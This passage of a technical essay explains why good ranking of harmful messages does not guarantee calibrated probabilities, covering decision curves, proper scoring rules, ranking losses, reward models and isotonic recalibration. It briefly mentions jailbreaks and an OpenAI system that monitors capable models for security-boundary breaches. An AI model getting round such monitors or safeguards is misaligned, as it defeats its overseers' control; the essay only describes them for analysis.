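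The service could fix this without probabilities. With enough labelled messages from its own traffic, it could try every threshold and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm, which for the understating filter might be 0.1 per cent. A good ranking and a representative labelled sample are enough for a single decision if the traffic and the harm from each kind of error are stable. Probabilities are more useful when the harm varies. A children's version of the service might treat a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and with a calibrated filter it could simply move the threshold to 0.1 per cent.

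Flores and colleagues point out that a single threshold doesn't require calibration everywhere. If a filter gives a message a 60 per cent probability of harm when the true probability is 90 per cent, a service with a threshold of 1 per cent will still make the right decision. Their condition is that the average rate of harm must be above the threshold among cases that score above it, and below the threshold among cases that score below it. This is too weak, because the condition has to hold at each score. If a filter gave the 9,000 safest of 10,000 messages scores above 2 per cent, and scored the rest correctly, it would flag all 10,000. The flagged messages would meet the condition on average, since 1.04 per cent of them are harmful, but 9,896 harmless messages would be flagged.

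### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whom to treat. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) starts from the threshold probability at which a patient would choose treatment, which reveals how the patient weighs an unnecessary treatment against a missed disease. If the threshold is t, the net benefit of a model is

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t)

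where n is the number of cases. At a threshold of 1 per cent, t/(1 − t) is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel one correct detection. A decision curve plots net benefit against a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Here are four points on the curves for the two filters, in net correct detections per 10,000 messages:

| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Accurate filter | Understating filter | Flag everything |
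|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 249 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 64.3 |
| 1% | 99 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 49 | 76.5 | 49.0 | −98.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 44.4 | 0 | −995.6 |

Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero. At 0.4 per cent, the tenfold error does no harm because both filters flag the same messages. At 10 per cent, the understating filter flags nothing, so it is no more useful than having no filter. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends net benefit for deciding whether acting on a model would do more good than harm, and describes sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve as statistical abstractions that do not directly show clinical value.

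Flores and colleagues use a variant that rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives. On any one dataset, the two versions differ only by a constant at each threshold, so the same filter always scores higher under both, but values from one version are not comparable with values from the other.

### A proper score as an average over costs

A service that doesn't know its costs might want one number that covers many possible thresholds. The Brier score turns out to be such a number. To see why, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, so that the best threshold is c itself. Suppose a filter gives a message a probability u. If the message is benign, the filter raises a false alarm whenever c is below u. Averaging that cost over all values of c from 0 to 1 gives

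∫₀ᵘ c dc = u²/2

If the message is harmful, the filter misses it whenever c is above u, and the average cost is

∫ᵤ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − u)²/2

The Brier score is twice the average cost-weighted error when every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally. If u is the predicted probability that a message is harmful, the message contributes u² to the score when it is benign and (1 − u)² when it is harmful. Weighting each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead produces the log score, which is −ln(1 − u) for a benign message and −ln u for a harmful one. Flores and colleagues credit the statistician Schervish with proving that every proper scoring rule is an average of cost-weighted errors, and that the rules differ in how much weight they give to each threshold.

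Equal weights work poorly for rare harms. Understating the probabilities tenfold raises the Brier score for the 10,000 messages from 0.0077 to 0.0099. About 92 per cent of that rise comes from the 100 riskiest messages, which both filters flag at a threshold of 1 per cent. Only 8 per cent comes from the 900 messages that the understating filter wrongly lets through, although those errors triple the loss from the filter's decisions.

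Flores and colleagues instead propose averaging net benefit over a chosen range of base rates. The user fixes the cost ratio and picks the lowest and highest base rates that seem plausible. The average is taken on a logarithmic scale of odds, so the step from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 counts about as much as the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The method assumes that harmful cases look the same whether they are common or rare, which may not hold for attacks. The paper also shows that AUROC corresponds to an average of accuracy over base rates, but only for calibrated scores, and with weights that come from the model's own scores. AUROC can therefore weight base rates differently for two models trained on the same data.

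### Comparing risks and adding them up

Comparing a message flagged for biological risk with one flagged for fraud requires scores that mean the same thing in both categories. A high AUROC in each category doesn't ensure this, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank messages within that category. Flores and colleagues found a medical example in a model that used intensive-care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. Its AUROC was noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. African Americans made up only about a tenth of the dataset, and Flores and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to generalise from.

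Comparing systems is harder still. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes a defendant in Iowa whom one tool rated as high-risk for another sexual offence and a second tool rated as average. The first tool had three categories and the second had five, so the labels alone cannot show whether either tool was wrong. Calibration would put the tools on a common scale, but they could still disagree about him. A calibrated tool's probability matches the rate of reoffending among people with the same score, and the two tools may group him with different people.

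Adding up expected harm is less demanding in one respect, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the stated risks are 0.1 percentage points too high for half the messages and 0.1 points too low for the other half, the expected number of harmful messages is still right. The accurate filter's probabilities for the 10,000 messages sum to 104, the true number of harmful ones, but the understating filter's sum to 10.4 because its errors are all in the same direction.

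### Releasing below a stated risk

Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if its filter misses harmful requests in fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages. The share of all messages that are harmful and missed equals the base rate times the miss rate. If 1 per cent of messages are harmful and the filter catches 90 per cent of them, it misses 1 message in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. To make this decision, the developer needs the base rate and the filter's miss rate at its operating point, but not a probability for each message.

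*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes a related numerical rule in an earlier xAI framework, under which the company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This rule limits the miss rate but not the false positive rate, the other half of an operating point, so a model that refused every request would pass. It also doesn't limit the number of harmful answers, which depends on how many restricted queries arrive. The post objects that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. xAI's current framework (2026) bases release on the estimated probability and severity of harm, but its acceptance criteria give no figure for how much risk is acceptable. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about Anthropic and urged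 it to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) comes closer to giving an absolute rate. Before release, OpenAI took conversations representative of recent traffic, had the new model write each final reply, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 1 violation in 2,100. This estimate meets the third demand, for correct probabilities, for the traffic as a whole. But OpenAI used it mainly to check that the model had not become much worse, and set no maximum rate. The estimate also depends on the labeller. Unless OpenAI corrected for labelling errors, a labeller with an FPR of 0.05 per cent would report about the same violation rate in traffic that contained no violations. The card also reports results on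 deliberately difficult prompts, and OpenAI warns that those error rates do not represent average traffic. They are still useful for deciding which of two models is safer, because that decision needs only an order.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both kinds of requirement, though for dangerous capabilities rather than for classifiers. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528, below the provisional warning level of 0.600. Testing the order is reasonable here because a laboratory would use the predictions to choose which variants to make first. In another test, the model scores every mutation that might appear next in an experiment, and OpenAI judges the resulting probabilities by their log score. Astra scored 13.13, well short of the warning level of 9.40 (lower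 is better).

Some monitoring requirements specify no rate. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors its most capable models during training and evaluation and pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under the cost rule, this sets a very low threshold for pausing after an alarm, as if a missed breach were far worse than a needless interruption. The requirement is practical only if the monitor's operating point keeps false alarms rare enough for staff to investigate each one within half an hour.

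## Does training a system to rank well spoil its probabilities?

Training a system to rank well can spoil its probabilities. A loss is the number that training tries to minimise, and a ranking loss doesn't penalise wrong probabilities, so they may end up with almost any values. Some ranking losses determine everything about the scores except a single constant, while others determine only their order.

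### What each loss fixes

Most classifiers calculate a raw score s, which can be any number, and turn it into a probability of harm p with the logistic function, p = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The raw score is then the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is the log score under another name. If a message's true chance of harm is p and the classifier states q, the expected loss is

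−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of expected cross-entropy with respect to the predicted probability q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals the true probability p. Cross-entropy is therefore proper, as is squared error, the loss that the Brier score averages.

The pairwise logistic loss instead takes one harmful and one benign message and depends only on the gap between their scores:

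−ln σ(s_harmful − s_benign)

Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss. The softmax loss, which compares a whole list of items at once, also stays the same when a constant is added to every score, as *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows. According to *Explain then Rank* (2024), Yan and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this is why such losses don't put scores on a meaningful scale.

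The gaps themselves do carry information. Suppose two messages have true chances of harm p₁ and p₂, independently of each other. The pairwise loss uses them only when exactly one turns out to be harmful. Among those cases, the first message is the harmful one in a share of

p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))

The expected loss is lowest when σ(s₁ − s₂) equals this share, that is, when s₁ − s₂ equals the difference between the two true log-odds. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on the pairwise loss therefore produces scores equal to the true log-odds plus one constant shared by all examples.

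That constant can still make the probabilities badly wrong. The 10,000 messages in the earlier example fell into groups with a 50, 5 and 0.1 per cent chance of harm. Adding 3 to their log-odds raises these to 95, 51 and 2 per cent without changing the pairwise loss.

Average precision (AP) constrains the probabilities far less. It changes only when two messages swap places in the ranking, so it gives training no useful gradient. To optimise it, developers replace each comparison between messages with a smooth function.

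| Loss | Where its expected value is lowest | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, squared error | True probability | Nothing |
| Pairwise logistic | True log-odds plus a constant | The constant |
| Softmax over a list | Logarithm of the true probability plus a constant | A constant for each list |
| AP | Best order | Any strictly increasing function of the scores |

These results describe the ideal case. A model trained with cross-entropy on too little data can still be badly overconfident. More data from the same population would correct that, but it wouldn't correct the constant that a pairwise loss leaves undetermined in the scores.

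### A theorem about average precision

Engineers prefer convex losses, which are bowl-shaped in the scores and so have no false minima. A loss is consistent for AP if minimizing it always maximizes AP. In 2012, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that no convex loss is consistent for AP. The paper calls a consistent loss "calibrated", which here has nothing to do with probabilities.

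Their proof uses a list of three messages. Suppose there is an 8/13 chance that only messages 1 and 2 are harmful, and a 5/13 chance that only message 3 is. The orders 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 both have an expected AP of 0.74, the highest possible, while 1-3-2 has only 0.71. Calauzènes and colleagues show that both of the best orders would have to be optimal under a consistent loss. If the loss is also convex, all the scores between those for the two orders must be optimal too. Some of these scores put messages 1 and 3 in a tie, and breaking that tie at random sometimes gives an order with a lower expected AP.

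The example works because the labels depend on each other. If they were independent, ranking the more likely positive of two neighbouring messages first could never lower the expected AP, so sorting by true probability would be best. Minimizing cross-entropy, which is convex in the scores, would produce that order. The theorem therefore matters little for a filter that scores unrelated messages.

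When labels depend on each other, ranking by correct probabilities can lower expected AP. Suppose the chance that only message 3 is harmful rises from 5/13 to 0.4, and otherwise messages 1 and 2 are both harmful. Messages 1 and 2 then each have a 60 per cent chance of being harmful, so sorting by probability puts them first, for an expected AP of 0.73. Putting message 3 first gives 0.75, because AP gives a lone harmful message as much weight as two harmful messages together. A perfectly calibrated filter would therefore have a lower expected AP than one that wrongly rates message 3 as the most likely to be harmful.

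The theorem is about whether minimising a convex loss gives the best order, so it doesn't show that optimising for AP makes probabilities worse. Cross-entropy's guarantee about probabilities still holds. The theorem also doesn't rule out non-convex losses, which Calauzènes and colleagues suggest trying.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is worse than to put a number on either. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, make this case for traffic. Chatbot developers rely on the same fact when they train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, on people's choices between two answers to one prompt. Both commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

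P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 mean a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the first answer, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. Even if that 73 per cent is well calibrated, it is not a measure of how likely either answer is to be harmful, since people can prefer one answer to another when both explain how to make a nerve agent.

People compare answers only within a prompt, so the free constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a refusal 3 and a dangerous answer 1 on a chemistry question, and gives two harmless answers 0 and −1 on a cooking question. A service that blocked every answer with a reward below 0.5 would let the dangerous answer through and block both harmless cooking answers. Subtracting 2 from both chemistry rewards and adding 2 to both cooking rewards would fix these errors without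 changing the training loss. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so its rewards may still track harm across prompts, but developers can only find out by testing it on answers labelled as harmful or harmless.

The gap between two answers' rewards reflects how consistently people agree about which is better, which may have little to do with how much better it is. If everyone prefers one answer because the other has a typo, training keeps pushing the two rewards apart, just as it would if the other answer were catastrophic. This doesn't matter for picking the best of several answers to one prompt, which requires only their order.

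Li and colleagues apply the formula to driving. Ideally, they would estimate the probability that a collision follows soon after each moment on the road, but collisions are too rare to label single moments that way. They instead build pairs in which one moment should be riskier than the other:

- a later moment in a sequence that ends in a crash or near-crash, against an earlier moment in the same sequence;
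- a moment from such a sequence, against one from normal driving;
- a recorded moment altered to be more dangerous, for example with a smaller gap between the cars, against the original.

Since these comparisons don't fix the scale, Li and colleagues add an anchor that pulls the scores of moments around impact towards a fixed high value and penalises other moments in a dangerous sequence for scoring above a lower limit. This fixes the top of the scale, but nothing ties a middling score to a rate of collisions. The gaps between scores can't be read as differences in log-odds either, because that result relied on pairs whose labels came from chance outcomes, and here the second moment of a crash sequence counts as riskier than the first by rule.

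The ranking is very good. Li and colleagues tested it on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from a study of 100 instrumented cars, holding out some events from training in each round. They calculated AUROC only over thresholds that catch at least 90 per cent of dangerous sequences. A neural network trained on the comparisons scored 97.1 per cent, against 84.0 for the best of four existing risk measures. Among thresholds where at least 90 per cent of warnings were correct, its longest average warning time was 4.3 seconds, against 3.5.

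They argue that ranking risks correctly is enough for warnings and for decisions that depend on the order of risk. This is true for a warning light, once someone has chosen a threshold using real driving data. But a car deciding whether to swerve into another lane has to weigh the probability of a crash against the danger of swerving, and this score doesn't give that probability.

### Training for both

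Online advertising needs both good ranking and calibrated probabilities, because an advert's place depends on the order of predicted click rates and its price depends on their values. In *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022) show how poorly calibrated a model trained only with a ranking loss can be. They trained the same kind of neural network with different losses on Web30K, a public dataset of about 31,500 search queries, and measured ranking with NDCG@10, which rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten places.

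| Training loss | NDCG@10 | Cross-entropy on test data | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.463 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Softmax | 0.458 | 23.77 | 0.55 |

The two models ranked about equally well. But the probabilities from the model trained with the ranking loss were far worse than giving every document 50 per cent, which would have a cross-entropy of 0.69.

One remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the softmax and cross-entropy losses, as Yan and colleagues did in 2022. This fixes the free constant, but Bai and colleagues point out that different scores minimise the two losses. Suppose two documents have an 80 and a 40 per cent chance of a click. Cross-entropy is lowest when their scores differ by the difference in log-odds, 1.79. Softmax loss is lowest when they differ by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, ln 2 or 0.69. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change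 their difference, so it can't remove the conflict. The conflict nearly disappears for rare events. With chances of 1 and 0.1 per cent, the two differences are 2.31 and 2.30. For a safety filter with a very low base rate, the weighted sum may therefore be less of a compromise than it is for clicks.

Bai and colleagues remove the conflict by converting each score to a probability before comparing it with the rest of the list, so that the true probabilities minimise both parts of the loss at once. They report that this method was the best or competitive at both ranking and estimating probabilities on three public datasets, and that it improved both in YouTube's search, which now uses it.

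*Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) lists several other ways to combine the losses. One adds an imaginary item to every list. If that item's score is fixed, adding the same constant to all the real scores changes the loss. Another gives the model separate outputs for "click" and "no click", so that it can adjust ranking and probability more independently.

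Work on language models has met a similar conflict between accuracy and calibration. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained small Qwen3 models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset. They compared cross-entropy training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning, chooses a label and earns a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. They also tried a joint method, which adds a cross-entropy term on the label to the reinforcement learning. The models were tested on the rest of the moderation dataset and on XSTest, a set of prompts they had not trained on. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, both in per cent:

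| Training | Moderation, 1.7B model | Moderation, 8B model | XSTest, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 16.2 | 81.8 / 17.3 | 83.6 / 15.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 83.7 / 3.5 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 86.8 / 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8 / 12.2 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 86.2 / 13.5 |
| Joint | 88.6 / 8.7 | 88.5 / 7.1 | 88.7 / 6.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but left the models overconfident. On moderation data, the 8B model trained with reinforcement learning was less than one percentage point more accurate than the one trained with cross-entropy, but its ECE, calculated from confidence in the chosen label, was nearly three times as high. The experiment measured accuracy rather than AUROC or AP, so it doesn't show which method ranks best.

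A reward for correct labels isn't a ranking loss, but it isn't a proper scoring rule either. A model that assigns a prompt a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe maximises its expected reward by always answering "unsafe". Yaldiz and colleagues found a further problem with written reasoning. When they sampled 64 responses per moderation prompt from the untrained models, at least 94 per cent of the responses gave the chosen label a probability above 0.99. Replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite label, taken from another example, flipped its answer at least 92 per cent of the time, and the new label again had a probability close to 1. The label's probability therefore reflects what the reasoning concluded and is little evidence of whether that conclusion is right.

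The joint method helps, but its extra term isn't quite proper. The term pushes a label's probability towards 1 when the label is right, but only towards ½ when it is wrong, because a lower probability would contradict the model's own reasoning. If a share a of labels are right, the term is lowest at a confidence of a + (1 − a)/2. At an accuracy of 88.5 per cent, that is an average confidence of about 94 per cent, so the model would be about 6 points overconfident even if training minimised the term perfectly. This is close to the ECE of 7.1 that Yaldiz and colleagues measured for the 8B model on moderation data.

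### Choosing a model by average precision

Developers can also lose good probabilities after training, when they choose which model to keep. RiskMonitor, which Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, designed for self-driving cars, shows how easily probabilities drop out of an evaluation. It reads the internal outputs of a car's planning system and estimates what the paper defines as the probability that the planned path leads to a collision within three seconds. (Coming within a metre of another road user counts.)

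Only about 8 per cent of the test plans led to a collision. To handle a similar imbalance in training, Xiong and colleagues weighted the data so that collisions and safe plans counted about equally. At a base rate of 8 per cent, this weighting alone would turn a true risk of 10 per cent into a stated risk of about 56 per cent. They also used focal loss, which is cross-entropy with less weight on cases the model already gets right. In their version, a plan with a 90 per cent risk has the lowest expected loss at a stated risk of about 69 per cent. Both adjustments preserve the ideal order of the plans, so a ranking metric wouldn't reveal either distortion.

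Xiong and colleagues evaluated RiskMonitor by AUROC, AP and precision at fixed recall. Across the four planning systems they tested, the stronger of its two versions had an AUROC above 90 per cent and an AP between 51 and 62 per cent. In a simulator, braking whenever RiskMonitor's score passed a threshold chosen on separate data cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. That use needs only a good ranking and a well-chosen threshold. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a future version could calibrate the risk and brake less hard when it is less confident, which would require accurate probabilities.

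A developer who chooses between methods by AP may pick one whose output is not a probability. One of the paper's simpler comparison methods predicts where other road users might be and calculates the probability that one of them overlaps the car. A variant instead uses the highest predicted density at any point on the car's path, which the paper notes is not a probability. With the same assumptions about uncertainty, the density had an AP of 22.6 per cent and the probability 19.0 per cent.

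The same thing can happen with checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Once a model classifies all its training examples correctly, it can reduce cross-entropy further just by making every score more extreme. Its ranking of new examples may hardly change while its probabilities become increasingly overconfident.

Suppose a later checkpoint of the chat filter triples the log-odds of each of the ten messages and also swaps the scores of G and H, which moves harmful H up one place. AP rises from 0.81 to 0.83, so a developer choosing by AP keeps the later checkpoint. But the benign message C now has a stated probability of 0.96 instead of 0.75. The Brier score worsens from 0.193 to 0.224, close to the 0.240 obtained by giving every message the base rate, and ECE rises from 0.22 to 0.26. Without the swap, the two checkpoints would have had the same AP, so the developer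 could not have used it to identify the better-calibrated one.

Differences in AP this small are often noise. A safer rule is to keep every checkpoint whose AP is within the margin of error of the best, then choose the one with the lowest cross-entropy or Brier score on held-out cases with a realistic base rate.

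## Can a good ranking be turned into trustworthy probabilities?

Yes, developers can recalibrate a filter's scores if they have labelled cases from the population in which it will run. How well this works depends on how good the ranking is and how many labelled cases they have, especially harmful ones. The mathematical guarantees are very weak for rare harms.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

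Two common methods adjust s, the log-odds of the filter's stated probability. Temperature scaling divides s by a positive number T. Platt scaling multiplies it by one number and adds another:

temperature scaling: p = σ(s/T)

Platt scaling: p = σ(a·s + b)

The developer picks the T, or the a and b, that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled cases. Both functions are strictly increasing if a is positive, so AUROC and AP stay the same.

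Temperature scaling corrects probabilities when every one is too extreme or every one is too cautious. If a checkpoint has tripled every log-odds, T = 3 reverses this exactly. But temperature scaling cannot move a probability across 50 per cent. In the earlier example of a pairwise ranking loss, the classifier gave probabilities of 95, 51 and 2 per cent to three groups of messages whose true chances of harm were 50, 5 and 0.1 per cent. Temperature scaling would keep the second group above 50 per cent, ten times too high. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −3 corrects all three groups.

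Platt scaling can fully correct a filter's probabilities only when its log-odds are off by a constant factor, a constant amount, or both. The filter that understates every probability tenfold gives the same three groups 5, 0.5 and 0.01 per cent, when the true rates are 50, 5 and 0.1 per cent. Even with labels for all 10,000 messages, the best Platt fit (a = 1.13, b = 3.16) gives them 46, 5.7 and 0.07 per cent. These are much closer to the true rates, but more labels wouldn't remove the remaining error.

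### Isotonic regression by hand

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the labelled cases. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) points out that the same function also minimises every other proper loss on those cases, including cross-entropy.

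The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function. It lists the labels in order of score, with 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives both their average. If the new block is lower than the block before it, those merge too. Here are the steps for eight newly labelled messages:

| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
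|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 0.20 and 0.30 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 0.40 to the block | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 0.65 and 0.75 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Add 0.55 to the block | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 1 |

The last merge is necessary because the average of ½ for the messages at 0.65 and 0.75 is lower than the value of 1 at 0.55. After that merge, no value is lower than the one before it, so the algorithm stops. A new message with a score of 0.60 would get a probability of ⅔. For scores between two blocks, developers either use the nearer block's probability or interpolate linearly between the two.

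On these eight messages, the Brier score falls from 0.225 to 0.167. AUROC rises from 11/16 to 13/16 because some misordered pairs are now tied. If each distinct probability has its own band, the ECE is zero whatever the labels are, because each block's probability is set to the frequency observed in that block. Developers therefore need a second labelled sample to test the new probabilities.

### The slope of the ROC curve

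The ROC curve shows where these probabilities come from. Suppose the threshold drops slightly past a score x, so that the filter also flags the messages scoring about x. TPR rises by the share of harmful messages that have such scores, and FPR rises by the share of benign ones. The slope of the curve at that point is the ratio of the two shares, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule,

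odds of harm at score x = slope at x × π/(1 − π)

This resembles the earlier formula for precision, which multiplies the same base-rate odds by TPR/FPR. TPR/FPR is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the operating point and describes all flagged messages together, while the slope of the curve itself describes only the messages at the threshold.

The share of flagged messages that are harmful can be much higher than the chance that a message right at the threshold is harmful. For example, the smooth ROC curve TPR = FPR^(1/9) has an area of 0.9. At an FPR of 1 per cent, TPR is 0.60, so TPR/FPR is 60, but the slope of the curve is only 6.7. If 1 per cent of all messages are harmful, a TPR/FPR of 60 means that 38 per cent of flagged messages are harmful, while a slope of 6.7 means that a message right at the threshold has a 6 per cent chance of being harmful.

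Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, show that the curve, the base rate and the overall distribution of scores together determine how scores and labels are related. An ROC curve with its thresholds marked is therefore enough to calculate a probability at each score, once the base rate is known. The area under the curve is not enough, because filters with the same area can behave very differently at the same score. The two filters from the discussion of false-alarm budgets both have an AUROC of 0.95, but the first filter's highest-scoring messages are all harmful and the second's are all benign.

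With the second filter, a higher score doesn't always mean a higher risk. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the chance of harm never falls as the score rises if and only if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The second filter's curve is flat at first and then vertical, so it isn't concave. Isotonic regression would merge the highest-scoring 5 per cent of benign messages with all the harmful ones. At a base rate of 1 per cent, every message in that block would get a 17 per cent probability of being harmful.

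A curve drawn from a finite sample without ties is a staircase, and its slope is always either zero or infinite. Read literally, it would give every labelled message a probability of 0 or 1. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that isotonic regression replaces the staircase with its upper hull, the shape of a string stretched tightly over it. For the eight messages, the hull has four segments:

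| Scores | Slope | Probability at the sample's base rate of 50% | Probability at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55–0.75 | 2 | ⅔ | 0.020 |
| 0.20–0.40 | ½ | ⅓ | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column matches the algorithm's results. The last column uses the same slopes with a realistic base rate. This correction is valid as long as the distribution of scores stays the same within harmful messages and within benign messages. The 1 and the 0 don't change, because an infinite slope gives a probability of 1 and a slope of zero gives a probability of 0 whatever the base rate.

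### When a calibrated ranking equals the truth

Menon and colleagues prove that a calibrated model with the best possible ranking gives every message x its true probability of being harmful, η(x). A model reaches the best possible AUROC by ranking messages in order of η(x), though this AUROC is usually below 1 because some messages are ambiguous. The model's scores are then c(η(x)) for some strictly increasing function c.

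If the model is also calibrated, then for every score s that it gives,

P(harmful | c(η(x)) = s) = s

Because c is strictly increasing, it has an inverse, and c(η(x)) = s means the same as η(x) = c⁻¹(s). Messages whose true chance of harm is c⁻¹(s) are harmful with exactly that frequency, so

P(harmful | η(x) = c⁻¹(s)) = c⁻¹(s)

Both equations give the frequency of harm in the same group of messages, so s = c⁻¹(s) for every score. Therefore c leaves the scores unchanged, and the model's score is η(x).

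The flat forecast and the perfect ranker that gives 0.51 and 0.49 show that both conditions are necessary. But in practice, nobody can tell from an AUROC whether a ranking is optimal. An AUROC of 0.97 might be the best achievable on one kind of traffic and well short of the best on another. Menon and colleagues recommend training a model on a ranking loss and then applying isotonic regression, but they note that their argument fails if the model's form can't represent the best order.

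### What a nearly optimal ranking guarantees

*On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2013) examines how much a good but imperfect ranking guarantees. It measures error as regret, which is how far a model falls short of the best possible result. Ranking regret is the best possible AUROC minus the model's own. Squared-error regret is the mean squared difference between the stated and true probabilities, which equals the model's Brier score minus the best possible one.

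Good probabilities give a good ranking without any further work:

ranking regret ≤ √(squared-error regret) / (π(1 − π))

Narasimhan and Agarwal call this relationship strong because the probabilities can be used directly as ranking scores, but it isn't necessarily tight. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the typical error in the stated probabilities must be no more than about 0.01 percentage points to guarantee a ranking regret of at most 0.01.

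In the other direction they prove only a weak bound:

squared-error regret ≤ √(8π(1 − π) × ranking regret)

The relationship applies to the scores after the best possible non-decreasing conversion into probabilities. It is weak because this conversion depends on the population, so developers have to estimate the conversion from labelled cases.

The bound above follows from a result by Narasimhan and Agarwal. They show that, for any relative weighting of misses and false alarms, the best threshold on a ranking has a weighted regret of at most √(2π(1 − π) × ranking regret). A calibrated model's Brier score is twice its weighted error averaged over all weightings, so doubling their bound gives the one above (2√2 = √8). The argument applies to the best conversion because that conversion produces calibrated scores and never makes the ranking worse.

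Suppose the base rate is 1 per cent and the ranking regret is 0.01, which an AUROC of at least 0.99 would ensure. The bound is then

√(8 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.028

But stating 1 per cent for every message can't have a squared-error regret above π(1 − π), which is 0.0099. The guarantee for a filter with an excellent AUROC is therefore almost three times worse than the guarantee for a filter that never looks at the messages. The bound improves on the flat forecast only when ranking regret is below π(1 − π)/8:

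| Base rate | Maximum regret of the flat forecast | Ranking regret must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.00012 |

If perfect ranking is possible, the bound is useful only if a filter for harms with a base rate of 1 per cent has an AUROC above 0.9988.

A bound that is too high doesn't mean the probabilities will be bad, but rare harms do cause a problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a perfect filter could identify all of them. The actual filter ranks 99 benign messages first, then the 100 harmful ones, then the rest. Its AUROC is 0.99. The best conversion has to give the first 199 messages the same probability, 100/199, and the others zero. This leaves a squared-error regret of 0.0050, about half that of the flat forecast, even though the developer labelled every message and made no mistakes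 in the conversion.

### What it costs to estimate the conversion

With only n labelled cases, isotonic regression has to estimate the conversion. Theorem 16 in Narasimhan and Agarwal's paper covers this by adding two terms to the bound:

96·√(2 ln n / n) + 2·√(2 ln(8/δ) / n)

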